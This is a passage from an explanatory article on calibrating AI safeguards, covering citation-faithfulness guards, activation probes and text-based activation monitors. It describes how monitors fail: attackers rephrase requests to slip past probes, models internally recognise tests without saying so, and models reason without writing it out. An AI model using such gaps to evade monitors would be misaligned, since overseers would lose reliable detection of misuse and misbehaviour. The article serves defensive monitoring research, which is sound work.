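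The guarantee also does not account for what the deleted claims contributed. Suppose an answer includes one claim that a drug is safe for adults and another that it can harm people with kidney disease. If the second claim has a low score, the method removes it. Everything left is true, but a patient with kidney disease would be worse off with the shorter answer.

### Checking citations

Another option is to leave the text alone and flag the parts that a person should check. OpenScholar and PaperQA2 are systems in which a language model reads scientific papers and writes answers with citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that looks for citations whose source does not support the sentence. A small language model, the verifier, scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the cited passage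 is to support the claim. If the score is too low, the guard looks for a better passage among those the system retrieved, and flags the citation for review if it finds none.

The threshold limits how many unsupported citations are missed, so it is calculated only from citations that people have labelled as unsupported. With 25 of these and a 90% target, the conformal rule flags every citation that scores at or below the 24th lowest of their scores. By the rank argument, the expected catch rate is 24/26, or 92.3%. An uncorrected threshold at the 22nd lowest score would be expected to catch 22/26, or 84.6%. Over 1,000 random splits, Goo and colleagues measured 92% for the conformal threshold and 85% for an uncorrected one. With 200 calibration cases, the difference was only half a percentage point.

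These are averages over calibration sets. A team that calibrated once on 25 cases would have about a 27% chance of a true catch rate below 90%, and a 9% chance of one below 85%.

The guard appeared to add very little review time, since a reader would have to check only a few citations in every hundred. With a threshold calibrated for a 90% catch rate on the full calibration data, it flagged 3.3% of the citations from OpenScholar and 6.1% of those from PaperQA2, averaged over four language models. It flagged 2.5% of the citations from the same models used without either system.

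The catch rate applies to individual citations, which makes it weaker than conformal factuality's guarantee for a whole answer. If a literature survey contains ten unsupported citations, a verifier with a 90% catch rate still misses one on average. The verifier also checks only whether a passage supports a sentence. When the researchers tested it on medical questions with known answers, its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the conclusion was right.

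Before calibration, people have to label which citations are unsupported, and automatic checkers can't replace them. Five checkers run on the same outputs gave rates of unsupported citations ranging from about 3% to about 18%. In a comparison of three of them, 60% to 80% of the citations flagged by one checker were accepted by another. A threshold calibrated on one checker's labels would guarantee only agreement with that checker, including its mistakes.

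### When the errors are harder than expected

The low review burden depended on which errors the researchers had used for calibration. Their unsupported examples paired a claim with another passage from the same paper that did not answer the question. Such mismatches are easy to spot, and the verifier gave them an average score of 0.20. Goo and colleagues then tried 71 harder cases, in which the passage discusses the right topic but contradicts the claim. These scored 0.50 on average. The table shows the results with the old thresholds.

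| Target catch rate | Threshold | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

Even the strictest threshold missed more than a third of the hard errors. Catching 90% of them required a threshold of 0.83, which flagged about 46% of the citations in the systems' answers. The verifier had an AUROC of 0.88 on the data with the harder errors. For that AUROC, the earlier bell-curve model predicts about 35% false alarms at a 10% miss rate, which is not far from the share flagged here.

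Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, of which 50 are unsupported, all of the hard kind. With the original threshold, a reviewer would check about 60 citations and find 18 or 19 of the 50 errors. With the new one, the reviewer would check about 460 and find 45. A team that had seen only the first set of results would have expected to find 45 errors by checking 60 citations. The researchers note that real errors probably lie somewhere between the two kinds, so the number of checks needed to find 45 should lie between 60 and 460.

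The researchers advise teams to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate on those that are unsupported. Taken literally, this advice would fail because errors that score above the current threshold are never flagged. If every labelled citation scores 0.42 or less, the new threshold cannot be higher than 0.42. The team needs a random sample of all citations instead. If 5% of citations are unsupported, it would have to label about 4,000 to find 200 errors.

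### Monitors that read internal activity

AI companies also monitor language models for misuse and for harmful behaviour by the models themselves. Some of their monitors read activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The simplest of these monitors is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in the activations, such as the one that appears when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

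*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes of this kind, and its findings shaped the probes Google uses in its Gemini models. Existing designs trained on short examples had trouble with long inputs. New designs fixed this problem, but handling other changes, such as conversations with many turns, also required more varied training data. Pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy while keeping computation low.

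One way to pair a probe with a slower classifier is to run the probe on every request and the classifier only on the requests the probe flags. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. By the union bound, if the probe misses 3% of harmful requests and the classifier would miss 2%, the pair misses at most 5%.

A newer approach turns activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to describe an activation and the other to reconstruct it from the description. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally identified its situation as a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true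 descriptions, so a description can read well and still be wrong. For this reason, the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

Such tools are becoming more important because the main alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Similarly, the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many techniques across the field are new and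 that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### What calibrating these monitors would take

Limiting false alarms would be fairly easy, because a company has a vast supply of ordinary conversations to calibrate on and needs only 999 of them for a limit of 0.1%. On a service with a million conversations a day, that limit would still allow up to 1,000 false alarms daily, so the company might want to calibrate on more conversations and set a much lower limit.

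Limiting misses to 1% requires at least 99 or 299 labelled examples of the harmful behaviour, depending on the kind of guarantee. Developers can collect that many requests for help with cyberattacks, because testers can write them and real users send them. But the guarantee assumes that future requests resemble past ones, and attackers change their wording when a request fails. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the probe misses can keep using it, and for that person the miss rate is 100%, whatever it was on the calibration set.

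Harmful behaviour by the model itself is harder to calibrate for. Real cases are rare, so researchers would have to stage most of their examples by putting a model in a tempting situation or training one to misbehave. If the model internally identifies the situation as a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, its activations may differ from those in a real case. A probe calibrated on staged examples could then respond partly to signs of a test, and its measured miss rate would be lower than the miss rate in real cases. Such a gap can be large. On the hard citations, a threshold meant to catch 90% of errors caught 37%.

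The labels are also uncertain. People can compare a citation with its source, but they may not be able to tell from a model's output whether the model meant to deceive someone or made a mistake. Lindsey notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If researchers used the activation tools to find this out, they would be calibrating the monitor partly on its own judgements. They could avoid this by limiting the monitor's task to actions that leave a record, such as deleting a log file or contacting a forbidden server. The guarantee would then cover fewer kinds of harm, but people could check every label.

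A company also has to repeat the calibration for each new model, because the same behaviour can produce different activations in a different network. The company can run examples from the old model through the new one, but this shows only how the new model processes the old model's failures. If the new model fails in different ways, the company has no labelled examples of those failures when it releases the model.
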